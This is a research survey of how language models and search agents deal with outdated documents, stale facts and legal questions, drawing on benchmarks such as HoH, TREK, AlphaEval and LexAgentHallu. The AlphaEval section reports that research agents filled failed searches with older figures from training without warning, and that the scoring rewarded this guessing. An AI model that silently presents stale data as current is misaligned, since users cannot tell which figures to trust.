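In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect begins to reach the position where the model writes its answer at around layer 31 of 80, and about three-quarters of it has arrived by layer 39. Attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions, is responsible for most of this early transfer. The researchers used ten questions to identify the individual attention units involved, then tested those units on ten others. The same units also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with checking whether a number exceeds a threshold. The models therefore seem to use general machinery for comparisons, rather than a special component,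 to decide whether a rule is still in force.

These results come from at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model had already switched answers correctly, so they explain how a model uses a date when it succeeds.

The failures have been harder to repair by changing a model's internal states. In the small models, the outdated sentence hardly affects the preference for the current answer in the first half of the layers but lowers it in the second half. Ahmed and colleagues tried shifting Qwen2.5-7B's internal states toward current answers. At best, this fixed 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than shifts in random directions.

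### Old and new versions side by side

A search often returns the new version along with the old one. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, a much larger benchmark for this situation. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, used software to find sentences whose facts had changed, and had a language model turn each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. For instance, the June copy listed Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household, while the July copy listed Lord Ashton of Hyde. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a searchable collection of 219,463 documents that includes the old versions.

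The researchers tested models on 10,000 of the questions. In the prompt, they gave the current date and the date each document was last modified, and asked for an up-to-date answer or "Unsure". The table shows how often the models gave a wrong answer rather than a right one or "Unsure". "Unrelated" passages are on a similar topic but don't contain the answer.

| What the model received | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
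|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 15% | 2% |
| Current passage, two unrelated | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Current passage, one outdated, one unrelated | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Outdated passage, two unrelated | 81% | 77% | 69% |

Replacing one unrelated passage with an outdated one made wrong answers three to five times as common, even though the current passage was still provided. For GPT-4o, which was tested on 1,000 of the questions, wrong answers rose from 4% to 15%.

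The last row is the most alarming, but it needs careful interpretation. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Unsure" 97% of the time, so with the outdated passage it made false statements where it had honestly declined to answer. These are not poisoned answers in Ahmed and colleagues' sense, because the model had no correct answer to begin with. If the only passage available names Lord de Mauley and is a few months old, repeating the name is reasonable, and a person would probably do the same.

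The order of the passages also mattered, and the better order depended on the model. With the two versions and five unrelated passages, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 41% of the time when the newest came first and 16% when it came last. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 11% and 22%.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, studied a closely related problem, in which an agent's memory accumulates several versions of a fact. For example, an agent may store that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and later that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both notes match a question about his team equally well. Across 468 such facts, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Moving the newer of the top two matches to first place raised the share of correct first results from 46% to 93%.

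That looks like a solution until a model reads the results:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-14B: no dates, dates shown | GLM-4.6: no dates, dates shown |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in order of similarity | 56%, 96% | 61%, 96% |
| Newer version moved to the top | 33%, 96% | 68%, 94% |
| Old versions overwritten | 98%, 98% | 97%, 97% |

Without dates, better ranking made Qwen2.5-14B's answers considerably worse, because the old version was still in the prompt and the model had no way to tell which version was current. When Murshed reversed the order of the same results, the change in ranking improved the answers instead. Overwriting the old versions solved the problem, and printing the year beside each version nearly solved it.

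Dates made almost all the difference in Murshed's test because a model given two versions with their years can pick the later one. They had almost no effect in the 50-item test, where the model had only a single old version and nothing to compare it with. Always choosing the newest version would also score nearly 100% on Murshed's facts. Dates helped less in *HoH*, perhaps because its passages are at least a paragraph long, while Murshed's are single sentences.

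### Ranking newer documents higher

Since models can't be relied on to discount an old document, Ahmed and colleagues tried to keep it from reaching them. They built a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It takes the four best matches and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit language about supersession

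Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. If the collection covers 2016 to 2026, an appeals leaflet from 2021 has a recency of 0.5 and one from 2026 has a recency of 1. Say the old leaflet has a similarity of 0.82 to the question and the new one 0.80. Ranking by similarity alone would put the old leaflet first. The re-ranker weights similarity and recency equally, so the old leaflet scores 0.41 + 0.25 = 0.66 and the new one scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90.

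The researchers tested it on a collection with one current and two outdated documents for every question. With correct dates, the rate of wrong answers fell in all four comparisons:

| Domain | Model | Similarity only | Re-ranked, correct dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 54% |
| | GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 56% |
| | GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

The gains range from 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four are statistically significant, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. Ahmed and colleagues call these figures poisoning rates, yet each matches a whole number of questions out of the full set of 100 legal or 87 medical questions. The figures therefore seem to include questions the models would have missed anyway, which makes them hard to compare with the earlier rates.

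When the documents had no dates, the re-ranker changed the results by four points at most, and made them slightly worse in one of the four comparisons. With incorrect dates, it never chose the current document in any domain, which is worse than ignoring dates. Dates can easily be wrong, since redesigning a website may put today's date on an old leaflet.

Favoring newer pages can remove current documents from the search results even when the dates are correct, because a newer page is not necessarily a better one. In *HoH*, a search that ignored dates returned the current document among its top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ranking older pages lower reduced the figure for outdated documents to 50%, but it also reduced the figure for current documents to 70%.

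*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in performance on questions whose answers don't change. It scored rankings on a scale where 100 means the right passages always come first. Adding a recency bonus with a method called TempRALM raised the score on changing facts from 62 to 78 but cut it on stable facts from 61 to 40. The paper also searched for better wordings of the instruction given to a re-ranker built on a language model. One wording avoided the trade-off, scoring 78 on changing facts without lowering the score on stable ones.

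Ben's decision dates from 2024, so any preference for newer text makes an answer based on the wrong rules more likely. He needs a temporal filter like the one in the German systems.

### How often a lone old document turns up

A single planted sentence is an unusual search result, and it might overstate or understate the danger. How often search returns an old document without its replacement depends mainly on how the replacement is worded.

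In *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) describes an engineer asking whether a vulnerability in lodash, a programming library, is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question almost word for word. The note announcing the fix describes a release and a version number, so similarity search ranks it 420th among 2,300 documents. Bacellar counted the top five results as complete if they included the document in force and no superseded document appeared without its replacement. They were complete for 27% of questions about security advisories, 17% of those about overruled Supreme Court cases and 6% of those about US drug records. A system that also looked up later documents on the same subject raised these figures to 98%, 93% and 77%.

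The search results affected the answers too. When asked about vulnerabilities that had a patch, GPT-4o-mini said there was none in 39% of questions, and in 16% with the better search. Bacellar chose fields where a correction reads very differently from the text it corrects, but successive versions of a statute usually share most of their wording, so a search is more likely to return both versions.

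A planted sentence is also clearer than most of what a search returns. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected web passages for claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Half of the passages took no clear position or didn't contain enough to settle the claim. Artificial test passages always take a clear position and contain enough to settle the claim, and the researchers concluded that such tests make models appear to rely on documents more strongly than they do. Ahmed and colleagues planted a one-line recommendation with no caveats, so their rates are probably higher than the same models would show on real pages.

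Newer models have also done better on longer passages, at least with general knowledge. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a false answer, and likewise counted only questions the model had first answered correctly. On trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer about 20% of the time when the prompt gave priority to the documents, and about 8% when the prompt let the model rely on its own knowledge. The averages for seven commercial models were 22% and 10%.

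That is far below GPT-5.5's 89% in medicine, but the two tests differ in the kind of error they use as well as in the length of the passages. An outdated recommendation may be more persuasive than a planted falsehood about a film or a city, because it agrees with years of textbooks and leaflets in the model's training data, while the planted falsehood contradicts what the model has read.

### Recording when a rule ended

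An outdated document can be marked as such, for example with a line at the top that reads "superseded on 1 January 2026". This is the obvious remedy if a large model behaves well once it knows that a rule has ended. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, considered it for a commercial system that answers questions from about 73,000 Chinese government and company documents, but decided against it.

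They give three reasons. The model has to follow that line even when another passage in the prompt matches the question better. When a document enters the collection, nobody knows whether it will be superseded, so each new rule means relabeling and reindexing the old documents. And a short line describes partial replacement poorly, as when a new act changes the deadline but leaves the rest of the section alone.

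Their system instead stores each document's dates and links to later versions in a database, and removes lapsed documents before passing anything to the model. On 200 questions it scored 97.7 out of 100, against 88.1 for a general search service given the same documents. The difference can't be credited to the version records alone, because the two systems also used different language models and search methods, and the researchers work for the company that sells the higher-scoring one.

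Whoever changed the rule has to supply this record, because an assistant can't always work it out from what it reads. Suppose an assistant reads that a deadline is 30 days, later that it is 14, and then that it is 30 again. The last source may be an old leaflet, in which case the answer is still 14, or the legislature may have restored the 30-day period. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, points out that the assistant has seen the same sequence in both cases, so no fixed method that uses only the values and their order can get both right.

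Yadav, who develops a commercial memory system, tested the first case on 130 changes to software settings. The system retired an old value whenever a new one contradicted it, and it answered 98.5% of questions correctly. After it reread the old statements, it answered 10.8% correctly. A rule never to revive a retired value raised accuracy to 97.7%, but under that rule the system would answer incorrectly whenever someone restored an old setting.

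Yadav also found that a small model was less accurate when the prompt included a setting's past value. The model answered 95% of questions about the current setting correctly when the prompt contained only the current value, but 85% when it contained the previous value as well, even though the text stated which was which. This fits the small models' weak results in the 50-item test, and it favors removing lapsed rules over labeling them when the question is only about the present.

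Removing outdated documents also carries a risk, since one wrong end date can hide the rule that still applies. In Wang, Jin and colleagues' system, software extracts the dates and people check the results. The system excludes a document only when the extraction is sufficiently certain, and otherwise only adjusts its ranking.

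## Web search on questions whose answers keep changing

In the experiments on outdated documents, researchers chose what the model read, but an agent on the open web has to find its own pages. A wrong answer may therefore come from a bad query, a missing page or a page the model misread. Hu and colleagues built TREK, published in October 2026, to distinguish these causes.

The name stands for Temporal Reasoning over Evolving Knowledge. The questions cover changing facts in general, in fields such as sports, finance and politics, so the study applies only indirectly to rules. Of its 144 questions, 112 ask for the answer as of 2025 or 2026, which resembles Anna's situation. Another 26 are set in earlier years, like Ben's, but the researchers don't score them separately.

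### Accuracy with and without search

The questions come from three existing sets. FreshQA, introduced in *FreshLLMs*, supplied 49 questions that combine several facts and have answers that change quickly. InfoDeepSeek supplied 31 questions written for agents that search in several steps. The other 64 are from SealQA, where each question was revised until leading models consistently failed it.

The table shows the share of correct answers for seven of the 13 models, all at high reasoning effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

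| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

Search helped every model, and generally helped the stronger ones most. With only 144 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to eight points, so GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini could be due to chance.

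GPT-5.4's 48.6% without search is surprisingly high for questions about changing facts. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) argues that strong models can often answer FreshQA and SealQA questions offline, by reasoning or from partial memory. GPT-5.4 answered 69% of the FreshQA questions without search, but only 30% of the SealQA questions. Without the high reasoning setting, it scored 22.9% overall from memory and 44.4% with search, so extra reasoning helped it about as much as search did on these questions.

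The choice of search tool mattered even more. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own web search, but when Hu and colleagues connected it to other tools, it scored 43.1% with Claude's search, 41.0% with a service called Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, all below its score with no search. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher with each of the four tools than without search, and did best with Claude's. Perhaps GPT-5.4 has learned to work with its own tool and relies too readily on poorer results from others, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this. The uneven benefit of web search on German law may have a similar cause.

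### Locating the fault

To find out why an answer was wrong, the researchers first checked by hand that the reference answer still held and that the grader had made no mistake. They then ran a program called TREKTrace, which relies on "gold" pages, the pages known to contain the answer. It works in four steps:

1. **Did the agent retrieve the evidence?** The program looks for the gold pages among the search results. If they are missing, a language model extracts the decisive statement from them and checks whether any retrieved page contains the same information.
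2. **If not, was the query adequate?** A language model judges whether the agent searched for the right subject, date and fact. A poor query makes it a *pre-retrieval failure*. If the query was sound but the results lacked the evidence, it is a *retrieval failure*.
3. **Can the model answer from the gold pages alone?** The program gives the tested model only those pages and asks again. A wrong answer here is an *interpretation failure*.
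4. **Does it fail when the other pages are added?** If the model passed the third step, it gets the pages from its original search together with the gold pages. A wrong answer now is a *distraction failure*.

In Anna's case, an agent that can't work out the 14-day limit from the new statute has trouble interpreting it. If the agent answers 14 days when given only the statute but 30 days when the old leaflets from its search are added back, the leaflets have distracted it.

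The program runs the third step even when the agent never found the evidence, so one wrong answer can have two labels. If retrieval succeeded and the model answers correctly in both reruns, the program labels the original error random.

Two PhD students checked the program's labels on 94 wrong answers and agreed with them closely (kappa 0.93). In the few disagreements, the program had labeled the answer a retrieval failure although another retrieved page contained the same information, so it slightly overcounts such failures. But the students were reviewing the program's labels and evidence, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had labeled the cases from scratch.

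### Wrong answers with the right page in hand

Hu and colleagues examined the failures of the two best systems most closely. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved a fault after retrieval, and 27.8% involved a bad query or missing evidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The percentages for each system add up to more than 100 because some failures received both labels.

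The researchers don't give the counts behind these percentages, but together with the published significance tests they fit 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini:

| Where the fault lay | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only after retrieval | 13 | 20 |
| Both in finding the evidence and after it | 3 | 6 |
| Only in finding the evidence | 2 | 0 |

In about three-quarters of the cases, the agent had found what it needed but still answered incorrectly. Distraction was the main reason. The typical agent could answer from the gold pages alone, but changed its answer when it also saw the rest of its search results. Those results often mix several versions of a fact with pages about something slightly different, and the agent has to work out which one fits the question. Interpretation failures became more common on the harder question sets.

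The two reruns also differ in how they handle blocked pages. The published prompt for the rerun with only the gold pages lets the model look for a cached copy, while the prompt for the rerun with all the pages tells it to use only the listed addresses. Some failures labeled as distraction may therefore have happened because the model couldn't open a page.

Many of the reference answers were themselves out of date, which is a more serious complication. With search, GPT-5.4 had 43 answers marked wrong and Gemini had 51, in each case 25 more than the number of failures reviewed. If the researchers checked every answer marked wrong, most of those 25 were probably correct. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the errors in the answer key arose because the true answer had changed, and another 10% because the gold page no longer supported the answer. They kept the original answer key for the published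 scores, so GPT-5.4's 70.1% is probably too low.

### Why other studies blamed retrieval

Hu and colleagues contrast their result with two studies from earlier in 2026. One is *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which they cite as finding that retrieval was the main bottleneck. *Doctor-RAG* sorts an agent's failures into format errors, reasoning errors, searches that miss despite a sound query, and searches misdirected by flawed reasoning. It counts only the earliest error in each run.

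This rule hides later mistakes, but it can't explain the whole difference. Applying it to the cases in the table above would move three of GPT-5.4's failures and six of Gemini's to the retrieval side, leaving 13 of 18 and 20 of 26 as failures after retrieval. The choice of models and questions is a more likely explanation. Jiao and colleagues used two models with about eight billion parameters and standard sets of questions that require combining facts. They also say the failures in one of their tests had diverse causes, with none dominant.

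The other study found that distracting documents did little harm to models that reason. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tested small models on sets of 18 documents, two of which contained the facts needed to answer. Models that answered directly often overlooked those two documents when they were in an unfavorable position, and telling the models which documents to use raised accuracy by up to 11 points. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B did about as well with all 18 documents as with the two alone. But the questions weren't chosen for having answers that change, so the other 16 documents were probably easier to dismiss than an old version of the answer would be.

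*An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge* tested models on 1,000 questions about recent facts. When a question depended on a single fact, the main problem was that the search didn't find it. Models made reasoning errors on questions that combined several conditions, even when they had the right evidence.

Anna's question is closer to the first kind, because her deadline is one number in one statute, while the TREK questions are mostly of the second kind. The finding that retrieval is no longer the main problem also depends on OpenAI's search tool, which Gemini used too because researchers can't see its own tool's results. Retrieval failures may well be more common with the tools that made GPT-5.4 do worse than it did from memory. If an office builds an assistant on a cheaper search service, the assistant may not find the current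 rule.

### Old pages are the easier kind of distraction

Live search results change from day to day, so the researchers also built a version of the test with fixed documents. This version addresses their objection that nearly all the misleading pages in earlier benchmarks, including *HoH*, are older than the page with the answer. A model can do well on those benchmarks by always trusting the newest page.

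The new test uses the same 144 questions and adds up to 20 misleading documents to the gold pages. The researchers illustrate the four kinds with a question about the most wins of the Grammy award for Album of the Year:

| Kind of page | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Outdated | Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins (true until February 2024) |
| Near miss | Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists (from 2026, but the question isn't limited to artists) |
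| Republished | The outdated claim about the tie, on an unreliable site with a 2026 date |
| Fabricated | John Hanes has six wins, on an unreliable site with a 2026 date |

A near miss for Anna would be a current, official page about a different benefit, whose deadline doesn't apply to her.

Three models answered from these documents and could not search. In the last two columns of the next table, half of the misleading pages are republished or fabricated. Each fake page has a suspicious web address, which the models can see in only one of the two versions of the test.

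| Model | Gold pages only | Outdated | Outdated and near miss | Fakes added, addresses shown | Fakes added, addresses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.8% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 63.9% | 61.8% | 43.1% | 34.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64.2% | 56.8% | 51.4% | 34.8% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered the models' accuracy by only six or seven points. Adding near misses lowered GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy by another nine, and fakes caused the largest drop. All four conditions had a similar number of pages, so page count doesn't explain the decline. In a separate check on 64 questions, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy changed little when the researchers moved the gold page or varied the number of outdated pages from five to 20.

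The TREK models always had the current page as well as outdated ones, and most documents were dated, so the models could pick the later version, as models did in Murshed's test. This explains the apparent conflict with the tests in which a single outdated sentence overturned most of a model's correct medical answers.

The conditions with fakes are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues prompted the models to find the latest value that still holds and to use "the document dates to order them". A republished page has a false date that is usually later than the gold page's, so a model that follows the instruction will choose it. When the addresses are hidden too, little remains to show which page is genuine. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could still identify the right answer each time, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others may have become unanswerable.

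The researchers also swapped dates or web addresses between the gold pages and the misleading ones without changing the text. Swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 points when the other pages were outdated, and swapping the web addresses lowered it by 23.6 points when there were fake pages. They conclude, correctly, that models rely more on surface signals than on content. This isn't obviously a fault. A careful person would also use the date and the publisher to choose between two pages that give different deadlines, because the text alone rarely settles it.

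### Three remedies at answer time

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of handling the documents before the model answers, none of which requires training. The simplest, re-ranking, scores each document by its similarity to the question multiplied by a weight for its age, and passes on the best ten:

weight = 2^(−(age in days ÷ 365)²)

A page's age here is the time between its date and the end of the year the question is about. A one-year-old page keeps half its score, a two-year-old page keeps a sixteenth, and a three-year-old page keeps 1/512. This may suit sports records, but a statute unchanged for three years would almost disappear from the results.

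In the second remedy, filtering, the model is asked to pick out the documents that meet every requirement of the question and discard irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy ones. In a second call, the model answers from the remaining documents. In the third remedy, the model lists the evidence and the candidate answer in each document, then compares the candidates.

Filtering was the only method that helped much, and it helped mainly against fakes. With the addresses shown, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. With the addresses hidden, both models' scores rose by about nine points. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash are unclear because the paper gives two different scores for the same filtering test, 19.8% and 41.4%.

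On genuine pages, whether outdated or near misses, no remedy improved GPT-5.4 mini or Qwen by more than 1.3 points, and most made them slightly worse. A firm whose assistant searches only its own policy documents would therefore have little reason to add a remedy, but an assistant that searches the open web might benefit from one.

The researchers take the success of filtering as a sign that models can judge evidence better than they do without being asked. The hints about dates in the Chinese Civil Code study suggested much the same. But the filtering prompt also includes an instruction to remove untrustworthy information, which the ordinary prompt lacks. Adding that instruction to the ordinary prompt would show whether the separate filtering step is needed.

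### Filling a failed search from memory

TREK calls for only the final answer, so a model has little room to report that its search failed. Research agents that write reports can point out gaps in their findings, but they don't always do so. In *AlphaEval*, published in April 2026, Lu, Xu and colleagues tested commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. Eleven of the tasks were to write reports on recent developments in technology.

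When a search failed to find current information on these tasks, the agents often put in older figures from training without any warning. Lu and colleagues attribute about 30% of the failures to this. One task involved the latest funding round, the Series F, of Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers:

| | Reference answer | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round | Series F | Series D |
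| Amount raised | $160 million | About $300 million |
| Company valuation | $8 billion | About $3 billion |

The model made the same mistake in two products, Claude Code and Cursor, so the model is probably the cause. Under the definitions used here, the mistake is a stale answer because the figures come from an earlier funding round, although the researchers call it a hallucination. A user would find it hard to catch because the three figures are consistent with one another and an old news story would confirm them.

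More searching did not prevent agents from filling gaps with old data. Opus 4.6 was the most prone to this, though it typically made 30 to 50 searches before writing, more than most of the other models. Gemini 3 Pro made 10 to 20 and was more likely to admit uncertainty. Yet Opus scored higher on these tasks, with 76 out of 100 in Claude Code against Gemini's 59. The scoring mostly rewards covering the required points, so an agent can lose more by leaving a gap than by filling several and getting one wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive to guess in ordinary benchmarks.

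The largest group of failures, about 35%, came from searches that reached the right field but missed the specific papers the graders expected. Another 15% came from agents that gave up or stuck to one search strategy, and about 10% came from agents that mixed up details from different sources.

The last 10% is the most relevant to repealed rules. When asked about failed start-ups, no model's answer included the distressed sale of Robin AI. The agents had searched for "AI agent startups 2025", which returned mostly success stories, and never for failures or bankruptcies. An agent that looks up a benefit by name could similarly miss that it has been abolished, because most pages about the benefit explain how to claim it.

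These shares are approximate. They come from only 11 tasks, and the researchers checked the grading of the reports against human experts but report no such check for the categories of failure.

### Today's figures for a past date

An agent can also search successfully but return data that is too new. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 research agents on 203 practical tasks in Chinese and English. GPT-5.6 Sol met the most weighted requirements, at 63.4%, and Claude Opus 5 was second at 56.1%. The other ten were below 50%.

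One of the agents' three recurring faults was using current web data when the task specified an earlier date, even though the prompt called that date "a hard cutoff" and told them to leave out anything newer they found. The researchers noticed this most in Hy4 Preview, a model from Tencent, but don't report how often it happened.

In one task, the user wanted a profile, as of 20 July 2026, of a popular software repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DeepSeek-V4 Pro instead gave figures dated 21 August. It reported 103,146 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, while the reference answer had 99,065. It also included code changes made in August.

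Unlike the report on Harvey, this one disclosed the problem. A note at the top said that GitHub's interface provides only live figures and that DeepSeek's data was about a month too recent. The grader correctly failed the report on the date requirement under the test's rules, but the user could see which figures to distrust. To get the July figures, the agent would have needed an archived copy of the page, just as Ben's assistant needs the old version of the statute.

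Another recurring fault was that some agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, asked the user a question before doing the research. Nobody was there to reply, so the run could end without a report, and the agent lost the points. This penalty makes sense when the task already contains everything the agent needs. But if a user asks about an appeal without saying when the decision was made, the agent should first ask for the date. A developer who trained an agent to score well on this test might teach it not to ask such questions.

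## Legal agents with search tools: what they invent and how training changes their searches

A legal agent can find the right statute and still misquote it, apply it to facts it made up, or answer a question the user didn't ask. Zhou and colleagues built LexAgentHallu, published in September 2026, to record such errors throughout an agent's work. The benchmark has 3,414 questions on Chinese law and 27 types of error in two layers, one for what the agent says about the law and one for how it reached its answer. Earlier work on invented legal citations, such as *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), dealt only with the first layer.

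### Twenty-seven classes of error

The classes form seven groups, shown here with examples from the paper:

| Group | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4 | Citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles |
| Doctrine | 6 | Calling a contract voidable when it is void |
| Procedural law | 5 | Giving the general limitation period as two years instead of three |
| Application to the facts | 4 | Saying that a couple divorced by agreement when the question doesn't mention it |
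| Planning and reasoning | 5 | Settling on a criminal charge before reading all the facts |
| Memory | 1 | Drifting from the user's question to another topic |
| Tools | 2 | Misreading a case date of 2018 as 2008 |

The first four groups make up the legal layer, and the last three make up the process layer. One mistake can count in both layers. For example, if an agent misreads a date in its search results and so gives the wrong deadline, it has made a tool error and a procedural-law error.

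The questions come from existing Chinese benchmarks and recent national judicial examinations. About 55% have a fixed answer, and the rest require a written one. Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six models had each failed it in all four attempts, so the error rates don't show how often an agent would mislead someone with an everyday question.

The filter is also more likely to keep questions whose official answers are wrong or out of date, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Two legally trained annotators checked the answers afterwards, but they spent only 170 to 250 hours in total, or about three to four and a half minutes per question.

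### Frequency and density

For every question, a language model turned the official answer into a checklist showing which legal classes apply, and legal experts corrected it. An LLM judge then read the full record of each run and decided, class by class, whether the agent had made that kind of error. The two main scores are:

hallucination frequency = runs with at least one error ÷ all runs

hallucination density = classes of error that occurred ÷ classes that apply, averaged over all runs

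Suppose an agent answers Anna's question about her appeal three times, and ten of the legal classes apply. The first answer has no errors. The second gives her 21 days instead of 14, an error in one class, and the third has errors in five classes. Two of the three answers contain errors, so the frequency is 67%. The density is (0 + 0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.2, which reflects how much worse the third answer was than the second, a difference that frequency ignores. Neither score counts repeats, so four invented statutes in one answer count the same as one.

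The researchers tested 18 agents. Fifteen of them came from running five general models in each of three frameworks, which are programs that organize an agent's steps. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, Plan-and-Execute writes a plan first, and LawThinker has a separate stage for checking what it found. All three frameworks had the same 14 tools, including statute search, citation checks and web search. The other three agents were LRAS models, which some of the same researchers had trained to search for legal information.

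| Model | Framework | Any error | Legal error | Process error | Density of legal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ReAct | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% | 0.279 |
| | LawThinker | 91.1% | 88.1% | 62.7% | 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | ReAct | 90.9% | 90.3% | 60.1% | 0.302 |
| | LawThinker | 90.9% | 90.0% | 46.2% | 0.279 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct | 95.7% | 94.4% | 82.3% | 0.345 |
| | LawThinker | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 0.355 |
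| LRAS-14B | Its own | 91.1% | 90.9% | 58.0% | 0.311 |

Across all 18 agents, 89.0% to 98.7% of runs contained at least one error. These figures count every class of error, not just citations of statutes that don't exist.

LawThinker suppressed process errors for only one of the five models, GPT-5.4. The other four made process errors in more runs with LawThinker than with ReAct, although the paper credits LawThinker with suppressing them. The checking stage didn't make legal errors noticeably rarer for any of the five.

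A score that fails an answer for an error in any class will be high even for a fairly careful agent. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of the classes it checked, each independently, and 15 classes applied, it would find an error in 54% of flawless answers. The real judge agreed with human experts on 86.9% of decisions, and the paper doesn't report how many of the disagreements were false alarms. Density is less sensitive to false alarms, and by that measure agents made 26% to 36% of the legal errors they could have made.

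Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. Agents made legal errors in nearly every run on tasks that require a long analysis, compared with 81% of runs when predicting a judgment and 82% when answering knowledge questions. The filter for failed questions can't explain why the long written tasks had the highest rates, because it wasn't applied to them. By area of law, the error rate was 95% in criminal procedure but 65% in jurisprudence. The researchers suggest that procedural questions depend on exact rules and deadlines, while theoretical ones involve fewer concrete details that a model could get wrong.

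### Right answers for wrong reasons

On the fixed-answer questions, an average of 68% of the runs that ended with the right answer contained a legal error, and 37% contained a process error. For example, an agent might correctly choose "14 days" from a list but justify it with a section that doesn't exist, and it would still get full marks on a test that checks only the chosen option.

Among runs that reached the right answer, between 61% and 78% contained legal errors for every agent tested, while the share with process errors ranged from 7% to 85%. The LRAS models had process errors in at most 10% of their correct runs but legal errors in about two-thirds. Training agents to search may therefore reduce process errors without making their legal reasoning more reliable. LRAS also has only one search tool, so it has fewer ways to choose the wrong one.

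Certain errors tend to occur together. The researchers measure this with lift:

lift = share of runs with both errors ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)

Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal occurred together 2.82 times as often as they would by chance, a lift of 2.82. The researchers attribute this to a shared mistake about procedural timing. That is possible, but the lift could also arise without a shared mistake, because many questions don't involve procedure. If both errors can occur only in the same 40% of questions and are unrelated within them, the lift over all questions is already 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. The strongest link the researchers report, with a lift of 7.07, is between confusion about the rank of legal sources and confusion between legal doctrines. These two errors probably apply to few questions as well.

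### Where a repealed law would be counted

None of the 27 classes is specifically for outdated law. Anna's stale answer of 30 days and the invented answer of 21 days would both be period errors, the class for wrong deadlines. The invented answer would also count as source fabrication because section 12(4) doesn't exist. The paper's own example of a period error, an answer of two years, is probably stale, because two years was China's general limitation period until the General Provisions of the Civil Law extended it to three in 2017.

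A judge could put a citation of a repealed statute in any of several classes. Suppose an agent applies the old Contract Law to a contract signed in 2024. The most natural class is citation–content misapplication, which covers genuine sources that don't fit the case. But hierarchy errors, which mainly concern the rank of legal sources, appear on the judge's form as "hierarchy or validity error", so a judge might choose that class instead. A very literal judge might decide that a repealed law no longer exists and call it fabricated.

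LexAgentHallu therefore can't show how many errors came from outdated law, or whether a drop in period errors came from fewer old deadlines or fewer invented ones. But the judge has to quote each passage it flags, so researchers could compare those passages with earlier versions of the law.

The statute search tool covers only law currently in force, so an agent would have to use web search to find the text that governs Ben's 2024 decision.

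### Outdated evidence in research reports

The same gap exists in DEFT, a classification of failures by general research agents that write reports. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, based it on about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts helped refine them into 14 classes. Made-up content designed to look scholarly was the largest class, with 19.0% of all failures, followed by gathering too little outside information, with 16.3%. Failing to verify sources accounted for 8.7%.

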